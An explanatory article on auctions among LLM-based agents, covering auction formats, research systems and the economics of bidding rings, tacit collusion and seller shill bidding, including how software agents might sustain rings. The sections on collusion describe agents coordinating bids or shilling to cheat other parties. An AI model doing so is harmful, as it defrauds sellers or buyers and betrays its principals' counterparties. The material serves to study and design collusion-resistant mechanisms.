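# Shill Bidding and Collusion Among AI Agents in Auctions

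## How auctions allocate tasks and resources among AI agents

An auction decides who gets something and at what price. Participants submit bids, and a rule fixed in advance determines the winner and the payment. Shill bidding and collusion are two ways of cheating in an auction. Bidders collude when they coordinate instead of competing, so that the winner pays less. In shill bidding, a seller poses as a buyer, or gets someone else to, in order to drive up the price. Both practices long predate computers, but software agents can now engage in them too. Developers have begun to let agents built on large language models (LLMs) bid against each other for tasks, computing time and goods, with each agent representing a person or firm, called its principal. Online advertising already uses automated bidding at scale, while most of the auctions among LLM agents described below are research systems.

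### Why run an auction at all

Work is usually divided among several models by a central controller, a program that picks a model for each job. The controller has to know which model suits the job and what the job will cost, but the agents or their owners may be the ones who have that information. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) argues for bidding using a simple theoretical model with two agents, a cheap one and a stronger, more expensive one. Suppose a finished task is worth $10, the cheap agent costs $1 to run and the strong one $3, and each knows whether it can do the task. If they bid prices and are paid only on success, the cheap agent wins whenever it can do the task, the strong one wins when only it can, and nobody spends anything on a task that neither can do. A controller that always picks the strong agent wastes $2 on every task the cheap one could have done, and running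 both in parallel wastes money every time. Bidding loses this advantage if the agents know nothing about their own chances of success that the controller doesn't already know.

The same reasoning applies to computing time. Providers of LLM services mostly sell priority in two or three fixed-price tiers, so they learn little about which users are in a hurry. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which users bid to move a request from the back of the queue to the front. In tests where users' valuations were independent of each other, the auction raised the total value users got from their places in the queue by 12–18.6% over an ordering that ignored bids, and average response times barely changed.

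Auctions can also allocate the right to speak. In Fan, Zhang and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents working as a team bid to send each other messages, and those with little to add per token stay silent. Each round has a budget of tokens, the word fragments used to measure LLM usage, and the auctioneer picks the set of messages with the highest total bids that fits the budget.

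### The standard formats, and an example

Suppose a seller offers one block of computing time, and agents A, B and C value it at 100, 80 and 50. In a second-price auction, agents submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, A wins, pays 80 and makes a profit of 20, and the others pay nothing.

In a first-price auction the bids are also sealed, but the winner pays its own bid. Bidding 100 would leave A with no profit, so A has to shade its bid, or bid below its value. How far to shade depends on what A expects B and C to bid.

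In an English auction, bidding is open and the price rises until one bidder remains. C drops out at 50, B drops out at 80, and A wins the block at about 80, as in the second-price auction. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until a bidder accepts it. A faces the same trade-off as in a first-price auction, because waiting lowers the price but raises the chance that B takes the block first.

In a double auction, competing buyers post bids, competing sellers post asks, and the market matches them. *IEMAS* (2026) uses one to match clients' tasks with LLM agents.

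Economists mostly judge these formats by revenue, the amount the seller collects, and by efficiency, which is high when the item goes to whoever values it most. The two can conflict when a seller sets a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell. With a reserve of 90, A pays 90 instead of 80, so revenue rises and efficiency is unchanged. With a reserve of 120, nobody buys, the block sits idle, and 100 of value is lost.

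Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in the second-price auction, meaning that it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the rivals do. A's bid determines whether A wins, but if it wins, it pays the highest rival bid, m, regardless of how much it bid. Since A's true value is 100, it profits from winning if m is below 100 and would overpay if m is above 100. A bid of 100 wins in the first case and loses in the second, and A doesn't need to know m to make it. If A bid 70 instead, it would lose to B's bid of 80 and miss a profit of 20. If B bid 110 against A's 100, B would win and pay 100 for something worth 80 to it.

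First-price auctions have no such strategy. Analysts instead look for an equilibrium, a set of bidding rules in which each bidder's rule is the best reply to the others'. With n bidders whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between zero and a common maximum, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n times the bidder's value. For three bidders that is two thirds, so A bids about 67, B 53 and C 33, and A wins and pays 67. The seller receives 13 less than in a second-price auction because B's value happens to be high. Under the same assumptions, the two formats bring in the same revenue on average, since the second-highest of three values averages 67 when the highest is 100.

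Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments extend the second-price rule to many items at once. Each winner pays for the loss its bids impose on everyone else. With one block, A still pays 80, because B would have won the block and gained 80 if A had stayed away. Harris and colleagues use VCG payments to charge for queue positions, and Fan and colleagues use them to charge for messages, in both cases so that bidders do best by bidding truthfully.

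In an auction that allocates a task, bidders name the payment they want, and the lowest ask wins. If three agents ask for their true costs of 50, 80 and 100, the second-price version gives the job to the first agent and pays it 80, the second-lowest ask. Asking for one's true cost is a dominant strategy for the same reason that bidding one's true value is in a second-price sale. The reserve price is the most the buyer will pay. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) proposes a reverse second-price auction in which model providers compete on both quality and price to serve a task. Contractors who collude try to raise the price above the competitive level, to what economists call a supracompetitive price, whereas colluding buyers in a sale try to lower it.

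### Two working designs

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, cut a hard question into pieces and auction each piece among models. A planner, itself an LLM, first writes a plan of at most four steps, and the system merges steps that depend closely on each other into task units. It then asks every eligible agent for a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that it can do the unit correctly. Models are often overconfident, so a calibrator corrects the number using a record of how confidence and accuracy have gone together on public benchmarks. The corrected confidence p goes into a formula for the bid:

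b = p^γ − β·C

Here C is a cost score between 0 and 1, computed from the agent's price and speed. β sets how much cost matters, and γ (at most 1) shrinks the differences between agents that are all nearly certain. The agent with the highest b does the work, and a final step combines the pieces into an answer.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, Agora answered 71.9% of questions correctly, against 68.1% for the stronger of its two models working alone. Half of that gain came from planning. An auction among overconfident bidders mostly selects the most overconfident one, and when Zhou and colleagues removed the calibrator, the auction's score fell to 67.5%, below that of the stronger model alone. On a visual mathematics benchmark, the uncalibrated auction scored four points below the better model.

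Bids in Agora are scores rather than offers of money, and the winner-selection rule involves no payment. The design therefore treats errors in an agent's reported confidence as honest and consistent. This is reasonable when one operator owns all the models, but less so if outside firms supply them and earn something for each task won. A firm could train its agent to report 0.99 where it used to report 0.8, and a calibrator fitted to the earlier reports would leave much of the inflation uncorrected. Agora has an optional second calibrator that keeps learning during use, but it needs someone or something to check the answers.

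Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, go further and use real prices. At each step, an unfinished task is auctioned in its current state, such as a question plus the evidence gathered so far. The highest bidder buys it, runs its LLM on the text at its own expense, and auctions the improved version to the next agent. Whoever finishes the task collects the reward. An agent that buys at 40 cents, spends 5 on computing and resells at 60 makes 15. Good early work attracts higher bids later, so agents are paid for their contributions without a controller having to work out who deserves credit.

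Gemp and colleagues compare three payment rules. Under the second-price rule, the buyer pays the second-highest bid, the previous owner receives the highest, and the platform covers the difference. A variant gives the previous owner only the second-highest bid, which removes the need for a subsidy but can underpay early contributors. Under the first-price rule, the buyer pays its full bid to the previous owner. They choose the first-price rule and give each agent a small neural network that learns how far below its value to bid.

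In a research task where agents sold evidence from separate document collections, this market succeeded 73.4% of the time. A single controller succeeded 48.4% of the time with the same small model and 78.8% with a much larger one, at about ten times the market's cost.

In the two second-price variants of this design, the experimenters fix every bid at the agent's estimated value, so those runs can't show whether agents would choose to be truthful. The first-price version doesn't need truthful bids, but it relies heavily on competition to keep bids up. When only one agent could buy at a given step, it learned to bid almost nothing, the agents before it could no longer cover their costs, and the whole chain failed. The market worked again when each step had a few rival bidders.

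*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) uses a dataset of 112 models and more than 30,000 prompts to test the same reliance, including in equilibria chosen to be as wasteful as nearly self-interested bidding allows. Gemp and colleagues summarise its result as high welfare whenever competition is strong enough. But its bidders each pursue their own profit. Buyers who coordinated would act as a single buyer, which is the case that broke the chain, and Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work. The agents in Gemp and colleagues' work also buy at one step and sell at the next, so each one faces the temptations of both buyers and sellers.

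### How well language models bid when nobody cheats

Auctions can give equally capable agents very different amounts of work even when all bids are honest, because agents can misjudge their own performance. Fradkin and Krishnan gave six models 93 software-repair tasks and asked each model beforehand how likely it was to succeed and how many tokens it would use. Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted a 93% chance of success on average and GPT-5.2 predicted 63%, but both solved 81% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 also predicted that it would use about 2,900 tokens per task but used about 25,000. Fradkin and Krishnan then converted the forecasts into asking prices and set each model alone against a randomly drawn ceiling price. Gemini won 85% of the auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%.

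Other researchers tell the model what the item is worth to it and study only its bid. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; updated September 2026) ran five models through synthetic versions of classic laboratory auctions, each with three bidders. The table gives the average distance between actual bids and the theoretical benchmark, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. The human figures are reconstructions from published summaries.

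| Bidder | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 24.8 | 5.6 | 47.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30.2 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 60.0 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 54.1 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 32.3 |

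In a private-value auction, as in the A, B, C example, each bidder knows what the item is worth to it. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of that value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and it overpays unless it allows for this, a problem known as the winner's curse. GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, is nearly perfect in private-value auctions but makes serious mistakes in common-value ones.

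*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* also reports the winner's curse in ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents. The agents bid too aggressively when their estimates were high, though feedback from past auctions helped. Against opponents who make these errors, the textbook equilibrium bid may no longer be the best response.

People usually bid too much in second-price auctions. In Shah and colleagues' second-price auctions with private values, however, most of the models that erred bid too little, and 81% of GPT-4o's errors were underbids. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) read the short plans that four older models wrote before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just under value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but has no benefit in a second-price one.

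Zhu and colleagues eliminated most of the agents' underbidding by replacing the sealed bid with a simpler format, an English auction in which the price rises on a clock and the agent only has to answer "stay" or "exit" at each price. With values between $0 and $49, the average underbid fell from $5.30 to $0.30 for Gemma 3 27B and from $3.30 to $0.50 for GPT-4o.

Newer models hardly need the help. Bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their true values by an average of three cents. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the second-price rule to refer to a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid its exact value before, was off by an average of $8.70. It had often correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

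Small models can also err by bidding too high. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a menu of bids, with the chance of winning at each, in auctions where the winner pays its bid. When their reasoning was limited to 768 tokens, the models' wrong answers tended toward the highest bid on the menu and cost 7–17% of the attainable profit on eBay data. Most of the loss disappeared when five of the models were given a much higher limit.

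### Who cheats, and how

The proof that A should bid 100 assumes that A acts alone, that the rival bids come from real buyers, and that each bidder is a separate party. Different people have reason to break each condition.

Bidders break the first by forming a bidding ring, a group that coordinates to win at a better price than competition would give them. If B agreed to stay out, A would pay 50. The seller breaks the second with a shill bid, which is placed by or for the seller and disguised as a real buyer's. A fake bid of 95, for example, would make A pay 95. A participant acting alone can break the third by placing false-name bids, which are bids under additional identities. This costs little when a new identity is only another software account.

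Rings also differ in how their members coordinate. In explicit collusion, bidders make an agreement, usually through messages. In tacit collusion, they coordinate without an agreement, through bids and prices alone, for example by each bidding less competitively as long as the others do. Investigators may be able to find the messages used in explicit collusion, but they have only the bids as evidence of tacit collusion.

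Those bids are hard to interpret when bidders make mistakes. If B misunderstands the second-price rule and bids 70, A pays 70, and the seller loses 10 even though nobody colluded. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) raises this problem for double auctions, where LLM traders settled on the competitive price less reliably than human traders do. A price that differs from the competitive level is therefore weaker evidence of collusion among LLM agents than standard economic reasoning would suggest.

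## How a bidding ring profits and holds together

A bidding ring makes money by keeping some of its members' bids out of the auction. In the earlier example, A, B and C value a block of computing time at 100, 80 and 50. In a second-price auction, A wins and pays B's bid of 80. If A and B form a ring, B stays out and A pays only C's bid of 50. The seller receives 30 less, which A and B can split between them.

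Graham and Marshall (1987) point out in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* that a ring gains only when it contains the two bidders who value the item most. A ring of A and C gains nothing, because B still bids 80. If all three join, A pays only the reserve price. In an auction for a task, if contractors with costs of 50 and 80 collude against a third with costs of 100, the buyer pays 100 rather than 80.

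### Why cheating pays in one format and not in another

Suppose B promises to stay out of a second-price auction and then bids anyway. A still bids 100, as it would without a ring, because the ring lowers the price by keeping B out and A has no need to lower its own bid. B gains nothing by cheating, since it could win only at a loss and a losing bid could at most raise the price A pays. The same is true in an English auction, because A stays in until the price reaches 100.

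In a first-price auction A pays its own bid, so the ring profits only if A lowers that bid. Assume for simplicity that the three know each other's values and bid in whole numbers. Without a ring, A bids 81 to beat B. If B agrees not to compete, A needs to bid only 51 to beat C. But B can then bid 52, win the block and make 28, nearly twice the 15 it would get by splitting the ring's gain equally with A. A can protect itself by bidding 81 again, but then the ring has no gain to share. Robinson's *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (1985) showed that rings are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed first-price ones, and suggested that this is one reason sellers use sealed bids so often.

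The second-price rule protects a ring even when the chosen winner isn't the member who values the item most, according to *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions* (Von Ungern-Sternberg, 1988). Suppose the ring chooses B to win and tells A to stay out. B can bid 1,000. If A stays out, B pays C's bid of 50, but if A bids, it would have to pay 1,000 to win.

Rings in first-price auctions have a further problem, which *Auctions and Bid Rigging* (Hendricks, McAfee and Williams, 2014) describes as a leak. When the ring lowers its bid, an outsider sometimes wins an item it would otherwise have lost, so bidders may do better by staying outside and letting others collude. Outsiders get no such benefit in an English auction, because the ring bids as high as its strongest member would have bid alone.

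### Choosing the winner and dividing the gain

Members of a real ring usually don't know how much the item is worth to each other, and if the ring asks, each has a reason to exaggerate to be the one who buys at a low price. Rings often decide who gets the item by holding a second auction among themselves, called a knockout. Graham and Marshall interviewed ring members and auctioneers, who described rings that buy the item, re-auction it privately and split the difference between the two prices equally. One retired auctioneer reported never having attended an auction without a ring in 40 years of work.

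An equal split gives ring members an incentive to exaggerate their knockout bids. Suppose A has bought the block for 50 and the ring holds a second-price knockout. If B honestly bids 80, A keeps the block at 80, there is 30 to split, and B gets 15. If B bids 95, A still keeps the block, there is 45 to split, and B gets 22.5. Hendricks and colleagues describe a ring of stamp buyers in the United States that went further and gave larger shares to members who bid more in the knockout. If members expect to profit from high knockout bids, the ring can outbid an outsider who values the item more than any member does.

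Graham and Marshall's solution is to fix the payments to members in advance. A ring centre, an outsider who acts as mediator and banker, pays each member a set sum before the auction. Members then send the centre sealed reports of their values. The centre sends the member with the highest report to the auction to bid that amount, and tells the rest to stay out. If this member wins, it pays the seller the auction price and pays the centre any amount by which the second-highest report in the ring exceeds that price.

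In the example, A pays 50 to the seller and 30 to the centre. The total of 80 is what it would have paid without a ring. The winner's total still depends only on other bidders' values, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for the same reason as in an ordinary second-price auction. The set sum makes joining worthwhile, and it doesn't distort the reports because no report can change it.

The centre breaks even on average if the set sum equals the ring's expected gain divided by the number of members. With three bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 100, a ring of two gains 8.3 per auction on average (the 30 in the example was well above average), so each member gets about 4.2. If all three join and there is no reserve price, the average gain is 50 and each gets 16.7. Graham and Marshall prove that, for any given reserve, each member's expected profit grows with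 the size of the ring.

Sellers set higher reserve prices against larger rings, which can leave ring members worse off than if they had competed. When values are uniformly distributed and there are fewer than five bidders, members of a ring that includes every bidder earn less under the seller's best reserve against the ring than they would by competing under the lower reserve the seller would set for honest bidders.

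### Rings without payments, and rings without control

Some rings can't risk payments between members because the payments could be traced. McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, call these weak cartels and show that in a single first-price auction they can do no better than submit identical bids. Every member who values the item above the reserve price bids the reserve, and the seller's tie-breaking rule determines the winner. If A, B and C do this with a reserve of 20, each wins a third of the time and their combined profit averages 56.7. A strong cartel, which can make payments, would have A win every time and share a profit of 80.

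The strong cartel can again use a knockout, this time a first-price one held before the seller's auction. If A wins the knockout with a bid of 60, it buys the block for 20 and pays B and C 20 each. Identical bids are also easy to spot. Hendricks and colleagues report that they became much less common after the US Federal Trade Commission prosecuted many cases in the mid-twentieth century.

Both of these schemes assume that members bid as the ring tells them to. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) distinguishes rings that submit their members' bids from rings that can only recommend bids. In a second-price auction the difference hardly matters, because a member told to stay out has no reason to bid. In a first-price auction, a ring that can only recommend bids can't suppress all competition between its members. If the strongest member bids low, another member will want to outbid it,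 so the strongest member has to bid higher than it would like. It will do that only if another member is bidding just below it. Two of the ring's bids must therefore be close together at least some of the time, and investigators can look for this pattern.

Such a ring can still do better than open competition, as one of Marshall and Marx's examples shows. In the example, rescaled to dollars, two ring members each value an item at $10, an outsider values it at less than $8, and bids are in whole dollars. Without a ring, the members pay at least $9. In Marshall and Marx's scheme, the ring randomises its recommended bids between $8 and $9, so a member told to bid $8 can't be sure what the other will bid. Both members do best by following the recommendations, and the average price is $8.67. The scheme assumes that the ring can decide who wins a tie.

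### A ring that members join willingly

Robinson's argument seems to rule out a stable ring in a one-off first-price auction. Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues, in *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants*, construct one by having a ring centre place the bids. In their model the auctioneer announces how many bidders have registered, but nobody can tell which of them represent rings. Several rings may take part. The protocol runs as follows:

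1. Each invited member either reports its value to the ring centre or declines to join.
2. If everyone joins, the centre registers only the member with the highest report. It bids what an independent bidder with that value would bid.
3. If anyone declines, the centre registers all the remaining members as separate bidders.
4. If everyone joins, the centre can also pay each member a fixed sum, whatever happens in the auction.
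5. A winning member pays the seller its bid and pays the centre a top-up. The top-up raises its total payment to what it would have bid in an ordinary first-price auction, given what it knows about the number of potential rivals, including those inside the ring.

Step 3 gives members a reason to join. If one declines, the auctioneer announces more bidders, and outsiders bid more aggressively because each extra bidder might represent another ring. The top-up stops members from getting the item cheaply by exaggerating, because the discount goes to the centre. If the others join and report truthfully, it is in each member's interest to do the same.

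Leyton-Brown and colleagues illustrate this with an auction for a block of time on a computer cluster. Each organisation acts as a ring centre for its campuses, which each want the block for themselves and may lie to head office. Values lie between 0 and 1. Three organisations register. One has three campuses, the keenest of which values the block at 0.9. The centre bids 0.7032 on that campus's behalf. If the bid wins, the campus pays 0.7649 in total, which leaves the centre with 0.0617. The centre gives 0.01 to each of its three campuses and keeps 0.0317.

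Without the fixed payments, members would earn on average exactly what they would earn if no rings existed, and the centre would keep everything the seller lost. Whoever runs the ring therefore decides how much its members gain. A company that ran such a scheme for its clients' bidding agents could keep most of the profit.

A member can exploit the protocol by reporting a low value to the centre and then bidding in the main auction under another name. This gets it the ring's low prices without the top-up. Marshall and Marx likewise find that hidden extra bids reduce a ring's profits in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. Joining also isn't the only equilibrium, because declining is a best response if everyone expects the others to decline.

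### How future auctions hold a ring together

Bidders who meet repeatedly can do without a centre that controls their bids, because they can punish cheating in later rounds. Suppose n bidders take part in a series of first-price auctions, each values every item at v, and the reserve price is r. If they compete, they push the price up to v and earn nothing. If they collude, the winner pays r and the ring has G = v − r to share, or G/n each. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a bidder puts on the next round's profit relative to this round's. For a member who sticks to the agreement, all present and future profits are worth

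G/n + δG/n + δ²G/n + … = (G/n) / (1 − δ)

A member who cheats bids slightly more than r and takes the whole of G once. The others then compete in every later round, so it earns nothing more. Sticking to the agreement is at least as good if (G/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ G, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

A ring of two bidders needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, a ring of five needs 0.8 and a ring of ten needs 0.9. A designated winner who considers keeping the money instead of sharing it faces the same calculation. The condition does not depend on G, so a ring that lowers the price only slightly needs as much patience as one that pushes it down to the reserve.

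The discount factor, δ, depends partly on interest rates and partly on the chance of another round. At 10% interest a year, δ is 0.91 for annual auctions, enough to sustain a ring of eleven bidders, and 0.992 for monthly auctions, enough for 126. If the chance of another round is 80%, a ring can have at most five bidders, even when interest is negligible.

The derivation rests on several assumptions:

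- Every bidder belongs to the ring, and nobody new arrives.
- All members have the same value, know it, and are equally patient.
- Nobody knows which round will be the last. If they did, cheating would pay in that round, which removes the punishment for cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start.
- Everyone notices a deviation before the next round and competes for ever afterwards.
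- No authority fines the ring.

Slow detection makes collusion harder. If a cheat can take G for m rounds before the others react, the threshold rises to (1 − 1/n)^(1/m). For five bidders and three rounds, the threshold is 0.93 instead of 0.8.

*Collusion enforcement in repeated first-price auctions* (Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption of equal, known values. Members draw a new private value each round, report it to each other (truthfully or not), and make voluntary payments after the auction. The figure 1 − 1/n appears again, with a different meaning. When the discount factor is at or below it, the ring gains nothing, because a slightly profitable agreement gives members only a slight reason to keep to it. Above it, some collusion is possible, but the ring achieves the best possible result only above a second, higher threshold. For uniformly distributed values, Zhang's formula puts that threshold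 at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.75 for two bidders.

None of this punishment requires a message, so the simple calculation is also relevant to tacit collusion, including among Q-learning bidders.

### Taking turns and splitting the market

A ring can avoid payments between members by taking turns to win, called bid rotation. Members must be more patient under rotation than if they shared the gain every round, because the member who has just won waits longest for its next turn. With equal values, that member will let another win the current item only if δ^(n−1) + δ^n ≥ 1, where δ is the discount factor and n is the number of members. The table compares the minimum discount factors.

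| Bidders | Equal values, gain shared every round | Equal values, rotation | Private uniform values, best possible collusion (Zhang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

When values differ from round to round, strict rotation also gives up some possible profit, because the member whose turn it is may not be the one who values the item most. If two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 100 and there is no reserve price, their combined profit averages 33 per item when they compete and 50 when they rotate. It would average 67 if the bidder with the higher value always won and paid nothing.

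Rings can recover part of the difference by rewarding losers later. Some track each member's wins and even them out over time. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn, in work surveyed by Hendricks and colleagues, find that bidders who can't communicate earn more than they would from simple rotation if recent winners get a lower chance of winning again, though they still earn less than the maximum possible. Communication helps because members can say when they particularly want an item, but it also creates evidence.

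If the seller offers several items at once, the ring can divide them immediately. *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities* (Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, 2001) gives an example with two items in simultaneous ascending auctions. Bidder 1 values the first item at 38 and the second at 8, and bidder 2 values them at 36 and 29. If they compete, bidder 1 gets the first item for 36 and bidder 2 gets the second for 8.

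To collude, both bidders start by bidding on the first item, which each likes best. When the first item's price reaches 8, bidder 2 switches to the second, because it would rather have the second item at 1 (a profit of 28) than the first at 9 (a profit of at most 27). Bidder 1 sees the switch and does not bid on the second item. The seller receives 9 instead of 44, and the bidders have communicated only through their bids. Either could return to competitive bidding if the other broke the pattern.

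Dividing the items can leave one bidder with less profit than competing would. In another of their examples, bidder 1 values the items at 96 and 72, and bidder 2 values them at 6 and 54. Bidder 1 makes 95 by colluding but would have made 108 by competing and winning both items. It colludes anyway because it doesn't know how weak its rival is, and collusion is more profitable on average. If the items are worth much more together than apart, rotation is better for the ring, since the winner of each round gets the complete set.

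Kwasnica and Sherstyuk tested these ideas on people, who played up to 25 auctions in fixed groups and could communicate only through their bids. Groups of two often colluded, especially if they had played before, but groups of five showed no sign of it. This fits the theory that collusion is easier in small groups, though the larger groups may also have had trouble settling on the same strategy.

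Both methods of sharing have appeared in real cases. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) examines school milk contracts in Florida and Texas in the 1980s, where courts convicted firms of bid-rigging. The cartel in one state divided the market, and the cartel in the other also paid members not to bid. Pesendorfer shows that both arrangements come close to the best a cartel can do when there are enough contracts to share among its members. In US spectrum auctions, some firms used the last digits of their bids to identify themselves or to indicate where they would retaliate. The Federal Communications Commission fined one of them, Mercury PCS, $650,000 in 1997.

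### What changes when the members are software

Software should make some of this easier. People have to meet or talk to hold a knockout, whereas agents could run one just before each auction and keep an exact tally across thousands of rounds. They could also check every published result and retaliate against cheating in the next round. When auctions happen every few seconds, interest hardly reduces the value of future profits, so the part of the discount factor that reflects interest is close to 1.

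Using AI agents may change trust within a ring more than anything else. A human ring can rarely take over its members' bidding, and Marshall and Marx show how much a ring in a first-price auction loses without that control. Software agents can hand their bids to a common program, and principals who hire the same bidding service may already have done this without intending to form a ring. But an agent's own promise to cooperate is less reliable than a common program, because its principal can change its instructions or replace it between rounds.

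Turnover of this kind also lowers the discount factor, which depends on the chance that the same bidders will meet again. Fast auctions don't guarantee that they will. Fast software also can't observe what the seller keeps secret. If outsiders are bidding and the seller doesn't name the winner, a ring member who unexpectedly loses can't tell whether an outsider won or another member cheated. A member who cheats under a second name creates the same confusion even when the seller publishes names.

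Bidding mistakes would make a ring harder to hold together. The language models in the earlier bidding experiments often misjudged their bids, and in a ring an error can look the same as deliberate cheating. If the members respond to any deviation by competing forever, one such error would end the collusion. A more forgiving rule would let the ring survive the error, but would also make it easier to cheat without being punished.

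Each agent's value is private, and faster communication doesn't make the agent report it truthfully. The ring therefore still needs payments or future favours, and digital payments leave records. If the item has a common value, some bidders may refuse to join. In a model by Hendricks and colleagues, a bidder with a high estimate prefers to stay out because members with low estimates would bid aggressively against it in the knockout.

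A ring that holds down prices gives other bidders a reason to enter, and adding a software bidder may take little more than a new deployment. The ring can try to recruit the newcomers, but each new member reduces every member's share. With 20 members, the threshold in the simple model is 0.95.

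## How a seller profits from shill bids, and which auctions prevent it

A seller can profit by entering fake bids, called shill bids, in its own auction. In the second-price auction for a block of computing time, A, B and C bid their values of 100, 80 and 50, and A pays 80. If the seller knows these values and enters a shill bid of 99, A still wins but pays 99, so the seller gains 19 and A's profit falls from 20 to 1.

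A shill bid of 101 would beat A, so the seller would buy its own block and collect nothing. By bidding 99, the seller risks 80 to gain 19, which makes sense only if the seller is at least 81% sure that A will bid that high.

In an English auction, the seller's shill can keep bidding until the price reaches 99, with the same result. A shill bid doesn't help the seller in the other two formats. In a first-price auction, A bids about 67 and pays its own bid, so a lower shill bid changes nothing and a higher one leaves the block unsold. In a Dutch auction, the shill would have to accept the price before A does, which ends the auction without a sale.

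A buyer of work can likewise place a fake ask to lower what it pays. If three agents ask for their true costs of 50, 80 and 100 in a second-price task auction, a fake ask of 51 cuts the winner's pay from 80 to 51.

Sellers rarely know beforehand what each bidder would pay, but bidders in a second-price auction reveal it in their bids. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, quote a Connecticut auctioneer who received high bids by mail from an elderly customer and admitted charging him his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. On eBay, software bids for each buyer up to a secret maximum. Zeng (2025), in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*, describes how a seller's shill can bid high enough to expose that maximum and then retract the bid.

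### A seller who knows only the distribution

Suppose two bidders have independent values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the seller knows nothing more. Without a reserve price, a second-price auction earns the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. With a reserve of 1/2, there are three possibilities:

- Both values are below 1/2 (probability 1/4), and nothing sells.
- One value is above 1/2 (probability 1/2), and the winner pays the reserve.
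- Both values are above 1/2 (probability 1/4), and the winner pays the lower one, which averages 2/3.

Average revenue is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12, 25% more than without a reserve. For any reserve r, the average is 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³, which is highest at r = 1/2.

A seller that has announced no reserve can earn the same 5/12 by secretly entering a shill bid of 1/2 before it sees any other bids, because the shill bid then has the same effect as a reserve price of 1/2. If the announced reserve is already 1/2, adding a higher shill bid without further information lowers average revenue.

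The best reserve for other distributions solves r = (1 − F(r))/f(r), where F(r) is the probability that a bidder's value is below r and f is the density of values. It doesn't depend on the number of bidders. If the values of A, B and C are uniform between 0 and 100, the best reserve is 50.

Sellers still have reasons to use shill bids as a hidden reserve price. A low starting price attracts bidders, and some platforms charge higher listing fees for items with higher starting prices.

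A shill bid can also act as a reserve price that the seller sets after seeing some of the bidding. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) analyses this for an English auction. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 100, there is no reserve, and all bidders but one have quit by the time the price reaches 30. The seller can sell at 30 or have a shill push the price to 50. The remaining bidder's value is above 30, so it exceeds 50 with probability 50/70, and pushing earns 35.7 on average. But if the price has reached 80, pushing it to 81 earns only about 77 on average, because there is a 5% chance of losing the sale. Once the price is above the best reserve, which is 50 here, the seller earns more on average by not shilling.

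That conclusion holds only if the distribution of values is regular, meaning that v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) rises with the value v, as it does for the uniform distribution. Suppose instead that most agents value the block below 20, some value it above 80, and hardly any fall in between. If the second-last bidder quits at 30, the remaining one is probably above 80, so the seller can push the price to 80 at little risk, using information that wasn't available when a reserve would have been set.

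Shill bids also help the seller more than a reserve price does when bidders learn about the item's worth from each other's bids. A fake bid then makes the item look more valuable, although bidders who suspect shilling will give less weight to the bids they see.

A seller that knows both values exactly can charge the winner almost its full value, which averages 2/3, but only while the bidders suspect nothing. If they realise that the winner will pay its own bid, they will bid half their values, as in a first-price auction, and average revenue will fall back to 1/3. A seller that can shill may therefore be no better off than one that can't, and it would like to be able to prove that it won't shill.

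### Shill-proof auctions

Komo and colleagues look for auction formats in which a seller has no reason to shill. They model shills as bidders who don't want the item and whose payoff is the seller's revenue. Shills see every earlier move in the auction, and real bidders can't tell who they are. An auction is weakly shill-proof if it has an equilibrium in which shills never bid because bidding wouldn't raise revenue on average. It is strongly shill-proof if even a seller that knew every bidder's value couldn't gain from shilling. The English auction is weakly shill-proof when it uses the best reserve price and bidders' values follow a regular distribution. It isn't strongly shill-proof, because a seller that knew A's value would push the price to 99.

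The Dutch auction with the best reserve price is provably the only strongly shill-proof auction that is both public, meaning every bidder sees every earlier move, and optimal, meaning it earns the highest possible average revenue.

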